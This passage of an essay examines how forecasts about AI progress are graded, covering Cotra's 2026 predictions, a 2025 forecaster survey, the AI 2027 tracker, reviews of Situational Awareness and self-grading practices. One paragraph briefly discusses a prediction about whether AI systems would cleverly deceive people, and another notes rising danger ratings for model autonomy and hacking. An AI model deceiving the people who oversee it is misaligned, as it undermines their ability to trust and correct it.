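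Judging a forecast by its spirit rather than its wording can also worsen the forecaster's score. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that could get into a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions, with formal proofs. She announced that AI had beaten her forecast, and readers replied that the systems still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She concluded that the forecast was ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. That ruling gives her a Brier score of 0.64 on the question. A literal reader could have left the question open and might have given her 0.04 at the end of the year.

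Checking forecasts early, as Cotra did in August, also distorts a scorecard. An event can count as soon as it happens, but its absence counts only when the deadline passes. Most questions settled before the deadline will therefore have resolved yes, which favors forecasters who gave high probabilities. Cotra gave five of her tasks 80% and five 20%, so a scorer in August would see some of her correct forecasts in the first group before any in the second.

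### A year of numerical questions

The best comparison for numerical questions is a survey of 421 forecasters that the AI Digest website ran for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed it with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the forecasters were fairly junior people in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
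|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench), human expert = 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software fixes (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
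| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, but the questions had flaws. The starting figures for two of the tests changed within weeks, when OpenAI reported results for a new model, so some forecasters worked from old numbers. The starting figure for revenue was more out of date, because OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion a year. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which was far too low, so the old baseline explains only a small part of the error.

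The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models in four areas. The median forecaster gave 60% to a rise for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, for an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category in April 2025. When a question depends on a company's own categories, a policy change can make it impossible to score, and a forecaster who correctly predicted danger in that area would get no credit.

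People who expected such powerful machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. Even with good rules and 421 participants, one year was not enough to show which group forecast better, for much the same reason that the persuasion tournament hasn't identified the best long-term forecasters.

### Who should do the grading

Authors have reason to grade their own predictions generously, but outsiders often don't know what the numbers mean. The blog Second Thoughts cited the AI Futures Project's figure of 80% as evidence that AI companies' revenue was behind the forecast in *AI 2027*. One of the scenario's authors replied that the figure was an average of revenue and company valuations, and that revenue was ahead. The outside grader of *What 2026 Looks Like* also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

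*AI 2027*'s own grading wasn't obviously more lenient than that of outsiders. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project by a consultant in Hamburg, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups make up 51% of the predictions, which the tracker calls broadly in line with the 65% pace in *AI 2027*'s own grading. But one figure is a share of predictions and the other is a speed, so they could agree only by coincidence. Rating a prediction "on track" before its date is also itself a forecast, and the tracker has no status for a failed prediction, so the lowest rating is "behind".

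The tracker's author thinks the predicted risks are arriving before the predicted capabilities. The main example is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, about a year earlier than the scenario had its AI doing so. This pattern could be important because slow takeoff is supposed to bring early warnings. But according to the post, most capability predictions are running behind, while its table marks only four predictions of any kind as behind. Predictions about risk may also be easier to confirm because they are looser, and the author has said the tracker is meant partly to create a sense of urgency.

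Some graders now leave much of the work to AI. *How did Leo do* (2026) assesses *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did most of the analysis, and Google's Gemini looked for errors. The evaluators added a section on the race with China after a commenter pointed out that the first version had neglected it, though it was central to the essay. The assessment also called a forecast of $100 billion in revenue by mid-2026 the clearest miss. Another commenter thought this harsh, since the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion, and the wording was later softened.

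A reader of that evaluation built a second scorecard with better rules. The reader graded each claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, and stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Of eight predictions, three were graded as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong. The wrong one was that openly published AI models would fall far behind secret ones. It would have been graded correct if it had meant only that the very best models would stay secret, but the grader rejected that reading because the essay's policy advice depended on the broader claim. Checking which reading an author's argument depends on is a useful way to decide what a strategic claim means.

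Self-grading seems to become less flattering with long practice. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual survey of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them the next year. Each prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The report counts 33 of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Kokotajlo's essay had a slightly higher share of hits, but this doesn't show that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster, because the two sets of predictions differ in difficulty and neither came with probabilities.

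### How few of the items are about strategy

| Record | Items | Items about how people or governments will respond |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad bet | 2 | 0 |
| Growth bet | 1 | 0 |
| *AI 2027*, numerical predictions for 2025 | 15 | 0 |
| Survey for 2025 | 11 | 1 |
| Cotra's forecasts for 2026 | 10 | 0 |
| Second scorecard for *Situational Awareness* | 8 | 2 |

Readers could dispute the last figure, which counts the claims about openly published models and about a US government project to build AGI, but either way only about three of these 47 items concern strategy. Test scores and revenue are easy to look up, so people write rules for them. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* notes that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned as they would a test score, because the claim holds until something goes wrong.

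The strategic predictions that do exist are mostly in the prose of the scenarios. One line in *What 2026 Looks Like* predicted that in 2024 AI systems would not cleverly deceive people, and so there would be no obvious warning shots. Its grade depends on the definitions that Shah and Hubinger disagreed about. When the grader tested whether an AI model could extract the essay's predictions, the model missed this line.

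One strategic prediction in *AI 2027*, under the heading "China Wakes Up", was that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together and give priority to acquiring computing power. In August 2026 the authors said that this didn't seem to have happened, and called that part of the scenario more of a miss than the part on coding. They aren't experts on China, and based their verdict on the assumption that they would probably have heard if it had happened.

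Public concern is the only strategic question on which two records contain numbers. The forecasters for 2025 expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* made a similar error, and in August 2026 its authors called their forecast of public attention their biggest mistake. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, because a person can worry a lot about AI and still name the cost of living first. But they raised this doubt after their forecast had failed, so the old measure should stay on the scorecard next to any new one.
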